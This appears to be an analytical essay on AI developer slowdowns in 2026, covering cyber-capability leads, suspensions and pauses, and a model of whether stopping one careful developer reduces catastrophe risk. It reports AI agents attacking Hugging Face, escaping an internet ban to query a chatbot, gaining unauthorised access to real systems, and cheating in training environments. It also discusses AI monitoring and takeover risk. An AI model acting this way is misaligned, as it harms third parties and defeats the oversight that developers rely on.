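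How soon rivals could match Mythos Preview depended on how far ahead it was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one score and found the model about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in late April, was 2 to 3 months ahead of the same trend, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, so Anthropic's true advantage may have been small.

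Some people who compared Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 that spring thought the two were equally capable. They had often looked at results for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, or used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. A harder test from the UK's AI Security Institute required a model to attack a simulated network from start to finish by itself. The April version of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, and no other model succeeded.

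Mythos Preview's lead was clearest in exploit development, turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and much less clear in finding flaws. The startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate the model. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Rivals may therefore have had little catching up to do in finding flaws.

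OpenAI matched the model's general ability quickly. GPT-5.5 Pro reached about the same ECI score 16 days after Anthropic's announcement.

The date is harder to determine in cybersecurity. In late June, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* mentioned two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American ones. But Epoch AI later estimated that open models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, were still six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October. Benchmarks on which the best models already scored close to the maximum may explain the difference.

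On Epoch AI's trend, a model as good as Mythos Preview was due in early November and one as good as GPT-5.5 in late June or July, a gap of three and a half to four and a half months. If OpenAI had progressed at the trend rate from late April, it would have matched Mythos Preview roughly between early August and early September.

OpenAI's next major model, Astra, arrived at about that time. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest danger level in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed this and reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark of exploit development that Epoch AI had used. Astra therefore at least equalled Mythos Preview on that benchmark. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen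 the answers in training, so it also tested the model on 20 newer flaws. Astra did far better on these than OpenAI's previous model.

OpenAI therefore seems to have needed about four months from the announcement to build a model that matched Mythos Preview in exploit development, and about five to release one. Several other developers were within half a year of the frontier in general capability that spring, but counting them was a poor way to predict how soon anyone would match this particular ability. On another cybersecurity test, CyScenarioBench, Mythos Preview completed 29% of its runs, while Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed none.

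Anthropic lost little of its position. If it had released Mythos Preview in April, it would have held first place on the ECI for about two weeks before GPT-5.5 Pro matched it. It took first place in June with Fable 5. Its coding product, Claude Code, also kept its customers while Anthropic was selling weaker models. In July, Bratton wrote in *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that the product's dominance was proving hard to weaken.

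The company's researchers could also use the model throughout. In an informal poll described in the essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, 130 technical staff estimated, on average, that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without any AI. Anthropic believed this less than doubled the overall speed of its research, because experiments also need compute. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that by August the company had another model, for internal use only, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

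Other decisions did slow Anthropic's research that spring. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which it trains models, for about a month starting in April. It had been adding environments faster than it could check them, and models were learning to cheat on some. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards. If Anthropic's next models came later than they might have, these measures are a more likely cause than the release hold.

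The hold mainly gave defenders a head start. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142% more serious software flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Part of this increase came from spending. Anthropic provided up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. But defenders did have a head start in exploit development, which OpenAI did not end within the nine weeks.

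### The government suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic began selling Fable 5, the US government forbade the company to let any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It objected that the method had uncovered only minor flaws, which GPT-5.5 and other public models could also find.

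The government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day, according to its post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The suspension lasted 19 days.

Anthropic's rivals had little chance to benefit from its absence. At the White House's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in stages. It gave a limited group of partners access on 26 June, according to a press release from MixRoute (2026), which resells access to AI models. The model was in wide use by 12 July, according to Willison. Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June but missed the date, according to Info-Tech's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). Z.ai did release a new model, GLM-5.2, in mid-June.

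A few users seem to have switched away from Anthropic. On OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, Anthropic's share of traffic fell from 20.7% in the second week of June, when Fable 5 came out, to 17.6% in the fourth. By then the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had 6.7%, while OpenAI's share rose by only about one percentage point over the month. Total traffic was growing, so Anthropic may have lost share without losing much business. Axios linked the rise of Chinese models to customers' efforts to cut costs, and GLM-5.2 would probably have attracted users even if Fable 5 had been available.

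Anthropic kept selling its other models, which limited the damage. Many customers may not have wanted Fable 5 anyway. Willison cited billing data from Ramp, which issues business credit cards. In that data, customers spent more on Opus 4.8 than on any other Anthropic model in July, weeks after Fable 5 had returned. He thought Fable 5 was less popular because of its price.

Anthropic's place in the capability rankings did not change either. Fable 5, the world's best released model, was unavailable for 19 days, but no rival had reached its ECI score by 1 September. GPT-5.6 would have scored lower even if OpenAI had released it to everyone at once. For everyday work, though, many customers need only a model that is nearly as good, and they had several to choose from.

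The directive may have slowed Anthropic's research slightly, because the company's own foreign employees also lost access to its best models for up to 19 days. The 14-day wait that Anthropic later chose for itself would affect them similarly. The size of any slowdown from the directive depends on how many of Anthropic's researchers are foreign nationals and how well they could work with an older model.

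The suspension is weak evidence about what happens when one developer slows alone. By late June the government was restraining both leading companies, which was closer to a short common rule covering two developers. Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, told Axios that AI companies had been leapfrogging one another rapidly and that this pressure had driven progress. That makes it plausible that a long suspension would have weakened the other companies' reasons to hurry, but 19 days is too short to change a research plan.

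### OpenAI pauses part of its training

OpenAI paused after the attack on Hugging Face, which it traced to its own agents on 20 July. It first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case what could restart. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, as it reported on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

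Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, noted that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. The largest run restarted on 28 August, so the hold lasted at most 39 days, counting from 20 July. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

Anthropic's first public response, on 14 August, suggested that it would carry on. It said that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if developers followed the safeguards in its latest report. Four days later, OpenAI announced its own pause, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the two companies as publicly diverging.

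Both developers had slowed down. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, along with some cybersecurity tests. Anyone judging the rival's reaction from its mid-August statements would have been wrong.

OpenAI's pause may not have caused Anthropic's. Anthropic acted after discovering that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in outside tests. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that some people in the industry credited the "Pacing the Frontier" letter instead. Gan's model predicts that rivals ease off when one of three developers nearly stops. Anthropic's behaviour fits that prediction, but a shared scare would explain it at least as well.

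Rivals' releases are weak evidence of how they reacted to OpenAI's pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, far too soon after the attack for the pause to have influenced its training. It released Fable 5.1 around the start of September, but had presumably been working on it for some time by then.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest run. The model scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI, which put OpenAI in first place after the pause. Willison quoted a report that OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35% since the start of the quarter, largely because of GPT-5.6.

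Astra was already well advanced when the pause began to affect OpenAI's work, so it is a poor measure of how much the pause slowed the company. OpenAI had announced the model on 2 August, together with ten new results it had produced in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), in *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026). The large runs that OpenAI held back longest were for future versions of Astra, so most of the delay should appear in the release dates of those models.

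OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Measuring that delay would require the release date it was planning in early July. Some of the delay was a hold on the release, because the company spent part of August testing safeguards against misuse by customers.

Unreleased models also kept advancing. According to Axios, OpenAI revealed five days after Astra's release that a more powerful model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The large run had restarted only 11 days before that announcement, so it probably contributed little to that model.

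The new monitoring, in which other AI systems check what a model is doing as it works, may cause a lasting slowdown. OpenAI estimated that it adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it monitors. If all the company's research needed such monitoring, and research speed rose with the square root of compute, research would be about 9% slower. After a little over five months, the company would have lost as much time as in a complete two-week pause. The actual slowdown is smaller, because monitoring covers only part of the work.

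The pause may also have helped OpenAI keep its staff. Its head of safety systems and several other senior people had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have gone without a pause. This is one person's judgement, but it goes against the common assumption that a company loses talent when it slows down. Slowing may drive away researchers who want to move fast, but some researchers leave because their company is moving too fast.

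OpenAI soon paused training a second time. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported that the company stopped training its most advanced models and stopped using the most capable ones internally. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that OpenAI had resumed both by 23 October, after barring internet access in frontier training.

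This pause lasted about a month, and OpenAI's own researchers lost access to the best models, so it was probably a more serious slowdown than the one in the summer. By late October, Claude Opus 5.5 was narrowly ahead of Astra on the Intelligence Index. Anthropic had presumably trained that model before the pause could affect it, so this shows only that a company can fall in the rankings during a pause.

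### Looking for the pauses in the overall trend

If the slowdowns of 2026 delayed the frontier much, the delay might show up in a measure of overall progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks one such measure, the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours.

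Progress has not stalled. In the 20 months after March 2025, the horizon grew from about one hour to 27, which is a doubling every 4.2 months. METR reported a faster rate in November, but the comparison is rough because METR has also introduced harder tasks.

But this trend could not reveal a delay this small. If every developer had stopped for two weeks, a 27-hour horizon would have been about 25 hours. If only one of four equal developers had stopped for two weeks, the average delay under independent search would have been three or four days, and the horizon would have been about 26.4 hours. METR's estimates for individual models are far too uncertain to show such a difference.

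Even a complete halt of 39 days at every company would have lowered the figure only to about 21 hours. Release dates vary by that many days for ordinary reasons. For example, Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro slipped from June to July without anyone announcing a slowdown.

Progress could have been delayed even if the trend stayed steady, because AI models are doing a growing share of AI research and progress might otherwise have sped up. The time horizons of released models can also make a slowdown look larger or smaller than it is. Holding back a release lowers them even though research continues, while a slowdown in training may not affect them for months.

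Timing also makes the effect of a slowdown hard to measure, because companies tend to pause after incidents that frighten their rivals too. In August 2026 the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, slowed down within weeks of each other after similar incidents. A researcher who treated Anthropic as an unaffected rival would have underestimated how fast the industry could have moved without OpenAI, and one who took Anthropic's pause for a response to OpenAI's would have overestimated how much a company can influence others by slowing alone.

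### How forecasts could provide a better test

A better test would start before the pause by recording forecasts of when each rival will reach particular capability levels. For example, forecasters could give a range of dates for when Google will first score 170 on the ECI, or when Anthropic will pass a certain cybersecurity score. Capability levels are more useful than model names because a company can put a famous name on a weaker model to meet a deadline.

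Companies rarely give warning of a pause, so forecasters would have to update their predictions regularly, perhaps every month. The last forecasts made before the announcement would then serve as the estimate of what would have happened without the slowdown. Forecasts can show whether rivals' dates moved, while the leave-one-out measure assumes that removing one developer leaves those dates unchanged.

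Forecasters could also make a second set of predictions, assuming that a named company will pause for, say, three months. Comparing the two sets would show how they expect rivals to respond. If the company then paused, researchers could check whether rivals sped up or slowed down as much as predicted.

One pause would still provide little evidence about how much slowing a single developer delays the frontier. Suppose forecasts of when the frontier will reach a given level are typically wrong by 30 days, and a six-week pause actually delays it by ten days, as expected if four developers search independently. It would take about 36 similar pauses to distinguish that delay from ordinary forecasting error. One pause could detect only a very large effect, such as a delay of several months.

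If Anthropic paused, researchers could better judge the effect on its rivals by comparing developers that seem to learn a lot from Claude with those that don't. A chip shortage or a new law would probably delay both groups, but losing Claude as a source would delay the first group more. The comparison would work best after a long pause in which Anthropic also held back finished models, since developers can keep learning from models already on sale.

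Researchers also need to know exactly what stopped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. Verification would also make the effects easier to study, because outside evaluators working inside a company could record when each training run stopped and restarted, how much compute moved to other work and whether staff kept using the best models. If such records had existed for both Anthropic and OpenAI, people would not have had to guess in mid-August which of them had slowed.

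Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run, from November to January, is a good opportunity to test how slowing one developer affects the frontier. Anthropic announced the delay's expected length in advance, and the effects on the frontier should come later, when the new model would otherwise have been ready. If forecasters record in December when they expect OpenAI and Google to reach the next levels, they will be a few weeks late but still ahead of most of those companies' responses.

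## Which effect fades faster as developers are added

Slowing a careful developer delays the frontier, but it also makes a less careful developer more likely to reach it first. Comparing the two effects requires a common unit, such as percentage points of catastrophe risk.

Suppose several equal developers search independently for a dangerous capability, such as AI that can do all AI research by itself. Each has a one-in-sixty chance of finding it in any month, and one careful developer permanently stops searching. Each month of delay lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, and the risk is 10 percentage points higher if a rival finds the capability first. These numbers are only illustrative.

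With *N* developers, the careful one has a one-in-*N* chance of being first. When it stops, its rivals take over that chance, which adds 10/*N* points of risk. The next table compares this added risk with the benefit of the longer wait.

| Developers | Cost of a less careful leader (points) | Gain from delay, own resources | Gain from delay, fixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
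| 3 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

If each developer brings its own compute and talent, stopping the careful one lowers the risk with three developers, makes no difference with four and raises the risk with six. If they share a fixed pool of compute and talent, stopping the careful one lowers the risk in every row.

The harm from slowing the careful developer shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, because that developer is less likely to be first in a larger industry. The benefit shrinks for the same reason. When developers bring their own resources, a larger industry also produces the next success sooner, so the benefit shrinks faster, roughly in proportion to 1/*N*². When developers share a fixed pool of resources, each one gets slower as others join, so the next success comes only slightly sooner and the benefit shrinks roughly in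 proportion to 1/*N*, like the harm.

### The wait for the next rival

Stopping the careful developer changes the outcome only if it would have been first. In that case the world waits for the next rival and then gets a riskier system. Stopping it therefore helps if

*m* × *w* > *d*,

where *m* is the number of points by which a month of delay lowers the risk, *w* is the average wait for the next rival in months, and *d* is how much riskier that rival's system is. With *m* at 0.5 and *d* at 10, the wait has to be longer than 20 months.

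When developers bring their own resources, *w* is 60/(*N* − 1) months, which is 30 months with three developers, 20 with four and 12 with six. In a fixed pool, *w* is 20*N*/(*N* − 1) months, which is 30 months with three developers and 24 with six, and never falls below 20.

The fixed-pool result holds only by a small margin, though. If rivals were 12 points riskier instead of 10, stopping the careful developer would have no net effect with six developers and would do harm with eight. Stopping it helps in an industry of any size if the gap is below 10 points, and never helps if the gap is above 20.

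The size of the slowed developer doesn't affect whether the slowdown helps. If the careful company were twice as likely as each rival to succeed in any month, it would be first more often, but the slowdown's benefit and harm would grow in the same proportion.

The other is the length of the slowdown. A temporary pause makes both the benefit and the harm much smaller, but reduces them in the same proportion. With these inputs, a complete six-week pause would lower the risk by about 0.08 points with three developers and raise it by about 0.07 points with six.

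### What a month of delay is worth

Published estimates suggest half a point a month is a little low. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75% with almost no dedicated effort. Dividing the difference by 120 months gives just under 0.6 points a month, but the two scenarios differ in many ways besides time.

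Estimates of the risk reduction per month are higher for a shorter delay at the most dangerous stage. In a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the United States regulates its own companies while staying ahead of China, and the risk falls from 75% to around 40%. The group thinks this strategy has about a year available, which would mean a reduction of almost three points a month. But part of that reduction comes from better safeguards, such as withdrawing a model that behaves badly. In Gan's model, a common rule that delays all three developers by 12 months cuts the risk from 75% to 47%, or 2.3 points a month. Each of the next 39 months of delay cuts it by only about one point.

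At 2.3 points a month, stopping the careful developer would help in an industry of up to 14 developers with their own resources, if rivals were only 10 points riskier. But someone who thinks the risk is as high as 75% may also think companies differ more in how risky they are. If rivals were 30 points riskier, stopping the careful developer would help only with up to five developers.

These estimates also assume that all the affected companies use the time well. When one company slows alone, its rivals get the extra months but have made no commitment about how to use them, and may spend them on products. Safety researchers elsewhere still benefit, and so does the slowed company if it moves its staff to safety work.

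Delay can even increase the risk. In Gan's model, every month that a capable AI system stays in use adds danger, so delay reduces the total risk only if safety research removes more danger than the extra months add. If people learned nothing from safety research, slower development would only expose them to the danger for longer, and stopping a careful developer would do harm in an industry of any size.

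### How careful the rivals are

If the rivals are just as careful, *d* is zero and nothing offsets the gain from any delay. With eight developers, that gain is only half a point.

*d* may be small for several reasons. In a discussion of *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a June 2026 LessWrong post, one participant argued that it hardly matters which company leads. If a sufficiently capable AI can solve alignment, any leader will use one for that, since no company wants to lose control of its own system. If alignment is extremely hard, every company will fail. This argument leaves out the cases in between, where an extra month of testing or a willingness to withdraw a model could decide the outcome.

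A commenter on Anthropic's June essay made a similar point about the extremes. If catastrophe is almost certain, stopping can't make things worse, and if it is almost impossible, a company has no reason not to race. In between, the commenter thought a company should race only if its advantage in alignment outweighs how much it speeds up the industry. The formula involves the same comparison, and the number of rivals affects the answer because it affects how long the world would wait for the next developer.

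Competition may also reduce the differences in how careful companies are. In Polborn's *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), competitors end up equally reckless even if they value winning differently. A company that began as the most careful would then be no more careful than the others, so no extra caution would be lost if it stopped. The result applies to competitors who are all trying to win, so it does not rule out a company that accepts a lower chance of winning to stay careful.

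When rivals differ in how careful they are, the effect of stopping depends on their average risk, weighted by how likely each is to take over. Suppose there are six developers, each with its own resources. If one of the five rivals is as careful as the company that stops, stopping does harm. If two are, it has no net effect, and if three are, it helps. Adding a developer shortens the wait for the next success, which weakens the case for slowing down, but a careful newcomer also lowers the rivals' average risk, which strengthens the case.

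Who finishes first may also matter less than the difference in safeguards suggests. The accident risks that Williams and colleagues describe depend on how many people use a model, not on who built the first one, and a developer that finishes later can still cause a catastrophe. If only half of the 10 points depended on who was first, the break-even point with own resources would rise from four developers to seven.

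If the slowed developer is the least careful, the leadership effect becomes a benefit. Suppose its system would be 10 points riskier than anyone else's. Stopping it lowers the risk by 8.3 points with three developers and by 2.7 points with six, again assuming each developer has its own resources. With six, 1.7 of the 2.7 points come from the change of leader and 1 from the delay. So when there are many developers, stopping a reckless one helps mainly by keeping it from being first. The benefit is larger if the others had been taking fewer precautions to keep up with it.

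### When rivals take over the resources

The results so far apply when the stopped developer's chips and staff stand idle or do other work. If they all go to rivals instead, the stop causes no delay and only its harmful effect remains. Stopping a careful developer then raises risk however many rivals there are, though the increase shrinks from 5 points with two developers to 1.3 with eight.

Even a partial transfer can reverse the result. In the fixed pool, stopping the careful developer helps only if rivals pick up less than 1/(*N* + 1) of its resources, which is a quarter with three developers and a ninth with eight. The threshold is low because stopping that developer helps only by a narrow margin even without a transfer. It would be higher if a month of delay were worth more.

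Chips move between competitors. One participant in the LessWrong discussion noted that xAI was selling a large part of its compute to Anthropic. If Anthropic paused and gave up that capacity, xAI could use it for its own models or sell it to another developer. A company that wants its slowdown to delay frontier progress should therefore keep its chips and use them for something other than capability research.

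The AI Futures Project's proposals for regulating American companies would have this effect. One would require a company to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research. Companies would have to publish the results of their safety research and, with some exceptions, the code, to stop them from disguising capability research as safety work. A company that slows alone could voluntarily divide its compute the same way, but keeping its staff would be harder than keeping its chips.

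### A developer with a clear lead

A leader on a known path can slow down without letting anyone else go first. Suppose a careful company is 12 months ahead of its nearest rival, the rival is 10 points riskier, and each month of delay to the frontier lowers the risk by half a point. A six-month pause lowers the risk by three points, and a pause of just under 12 months lowers it by almost six. The company stays in front in both cases. If it pauses for 18 months, the rival overtakes it after 12. If the rival then reaches the dangerous capability first, the delay still lowers the risk by only six points, while the change of leader raises it by 10. The company should therefore pause for less than its lead. Giving up first place completely would reduce the risk overall only if the lead were more than 20 months.

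*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a draft plan for a responsible company that leads by one to 12 months, uses similar reasoning. The company keeps improving its models until they can take over AI research and safety work. Then it pauses and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy, saving some so that the AI systems can proceed carefully afterwards. The pause comes late because better models can do more safety work in each month of it. The planners don't think this makes the company safe, and say an AI takeover is arguably still the most likely outcome.

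Using up a lead also has a downside if the race continues afterwards. In Gan's model, using up a one-year lead over two equally advanced rivals lowers a developer's chance of commercial leadership from 55% to about 33%. If commercial leadership also determined whose system mattered most, the loss would be about 2.2 of the 10 points, compared with a gain of six points from the delay. With eight developers, the loss would be about 1.4 points. The pause is still worthwhile in both cases.

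The relevant lead is the time the runner-up would need to catch up without the leader's help. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months, but thinks China would take about a year to catch up if all American companies stopped, because it learns so much from them. At half a point a month, that year amounts to six points. A single American company has a much shorter lead, because its nearest rival is usually another American company.

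The record of released models suggests that if OpenAI stopped for good, the next developer would need seven weeks to four months to replace it. If each month of delay lowered risk by half a point, this delay would lower it by between 0.8 and 2.1 points. Stopping would then help only if the next developer were less than about two points riskier than OpenAI, and perhaps less than one. At Gan's 2.3 points a month, the limit would be between four and ten points.

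These waits are far shorter than the 12 to 30 months that the independent-search model gives for three to six developers. So for capabilities on a known path, that model makes stopping a careful developer look much better than it is.

### Influence that does not shrink

A company may also affect the risk through its influence on rivals and lawmakers, which need not shrink as the industry grows. Suppose a careful developer's influence lowers the risk by two points, however many rivals it has, and stopping would end that influence. The total harm from stopping is then 2 + 10/*N* points. With three developers this is 5.3 points, slightly more than the gain of five, so stopping helps only in an industry of two. This is true both with a fixed pool and with own resources. As more developers join, the 10/*N* term and the gain both shrink towards zero, so whether stopping helps depends mainly on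 the lost influence.

But a company might gain influence by stopping. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* describes a scenario in which Anthropic pauses for three months, puts all its resources into safety, lets outsiders verify this, and asks other companies to join. It predicts enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow, partly because their leaders had said they would stop if others did. It also says governments notice such sacrifices, citing the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office, who called for a German AI safety institute after Anthropic withheld Mythos. But the model's hacking abilities might have prompted that call anyway. One commenter replied that a company can do this only once and that it is very unlikely to lead to a global pause.

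Even a fairly low chance of delaying all developers could offset the harm of stopping the careful one. If each developer has its own resources, that net harm is greatest with seven or eight developers, at 0.7 points. A one-year delay for everyone would offset six points of harm. Stopping would therefore break even in an industry of that size if it had a 12% chance of causing such a delay, provided the company lost no other influence. Nobody knows whether the chance is closer to 12% or 1%, and it would depend on the political mood and on how convincing the pause was.

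Safety research is another way a company can keep influence after falling behind. The roadmap summary considers a responsible leader that stops, lets others overtake it, and works full-time on safety methods for whoever is ahead. If those methods lowered every rival's risk by one point, the benefit would be one point however many rivals there were. The planners worry that competitors would fail to apply the methods properly, but say a company should be wary of this objection because it is self-serving. They also doubt that any chief executive would agree to the plan.

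A careful company's presence can also make its rivals less careful. A comment on *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* argues that Anthropic pushes other companies to release products a little sooner and with less care. Even a company that ignores catastrophic risk has ordinary reasons to fix a faulty product before selling it, but it is more tempted to skip this when a serious competitor might release first. The commenter thinks the effect is small but real, because many companies build AI but few are at the frontier. If so, part of the influence a company loses by stopping was harmful.

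One reader of *How to think about slowing AI*, a contribution to a forum debate about an AI pause, complained that such arguments treat companies as "spherical AI labs in a vacuum". The complaint also applies to the calculation here. The direct effects of stopping one of six developers nearly cancel, so a modest political effect in either direction would outweigh the difference.

### Why the number alone is not enough

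Slowing one developer can do harm in a small industry and help in a large one, although adding rivals usually weakens the case for it. Suppose there are two developers with their own resources, and the careful one is 40 points safer than its rival. Stopping the careful one gains 15 points from delay and loses 20 from the change of leader, a net loss of five points. If there are six developers and the rivals are only three points riskier than the careful one, stopping it gains one point from delay and loses half a point from the change of leader, a net gain of half a point.

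Whether a particular slowdown would help depends on how soon the next developer would reach the same capability, how much safer the world would become in the meantime, and how much riskier that developer's system would be. It also depends on how much of the slowed company's compute and talent its rivals would take over, and whether the company would gain or lose influence. The number of developers affects most of these factors but doesn't determine any of them. The wait for the next developer is probably the easiest to estimate, because forecasters can check their predictions against release dates. The difference in risk is much harder to estimate, because it requires comparing how well companies' safeguards, which are partly secret, would prevent a catastrophe that has not happened.
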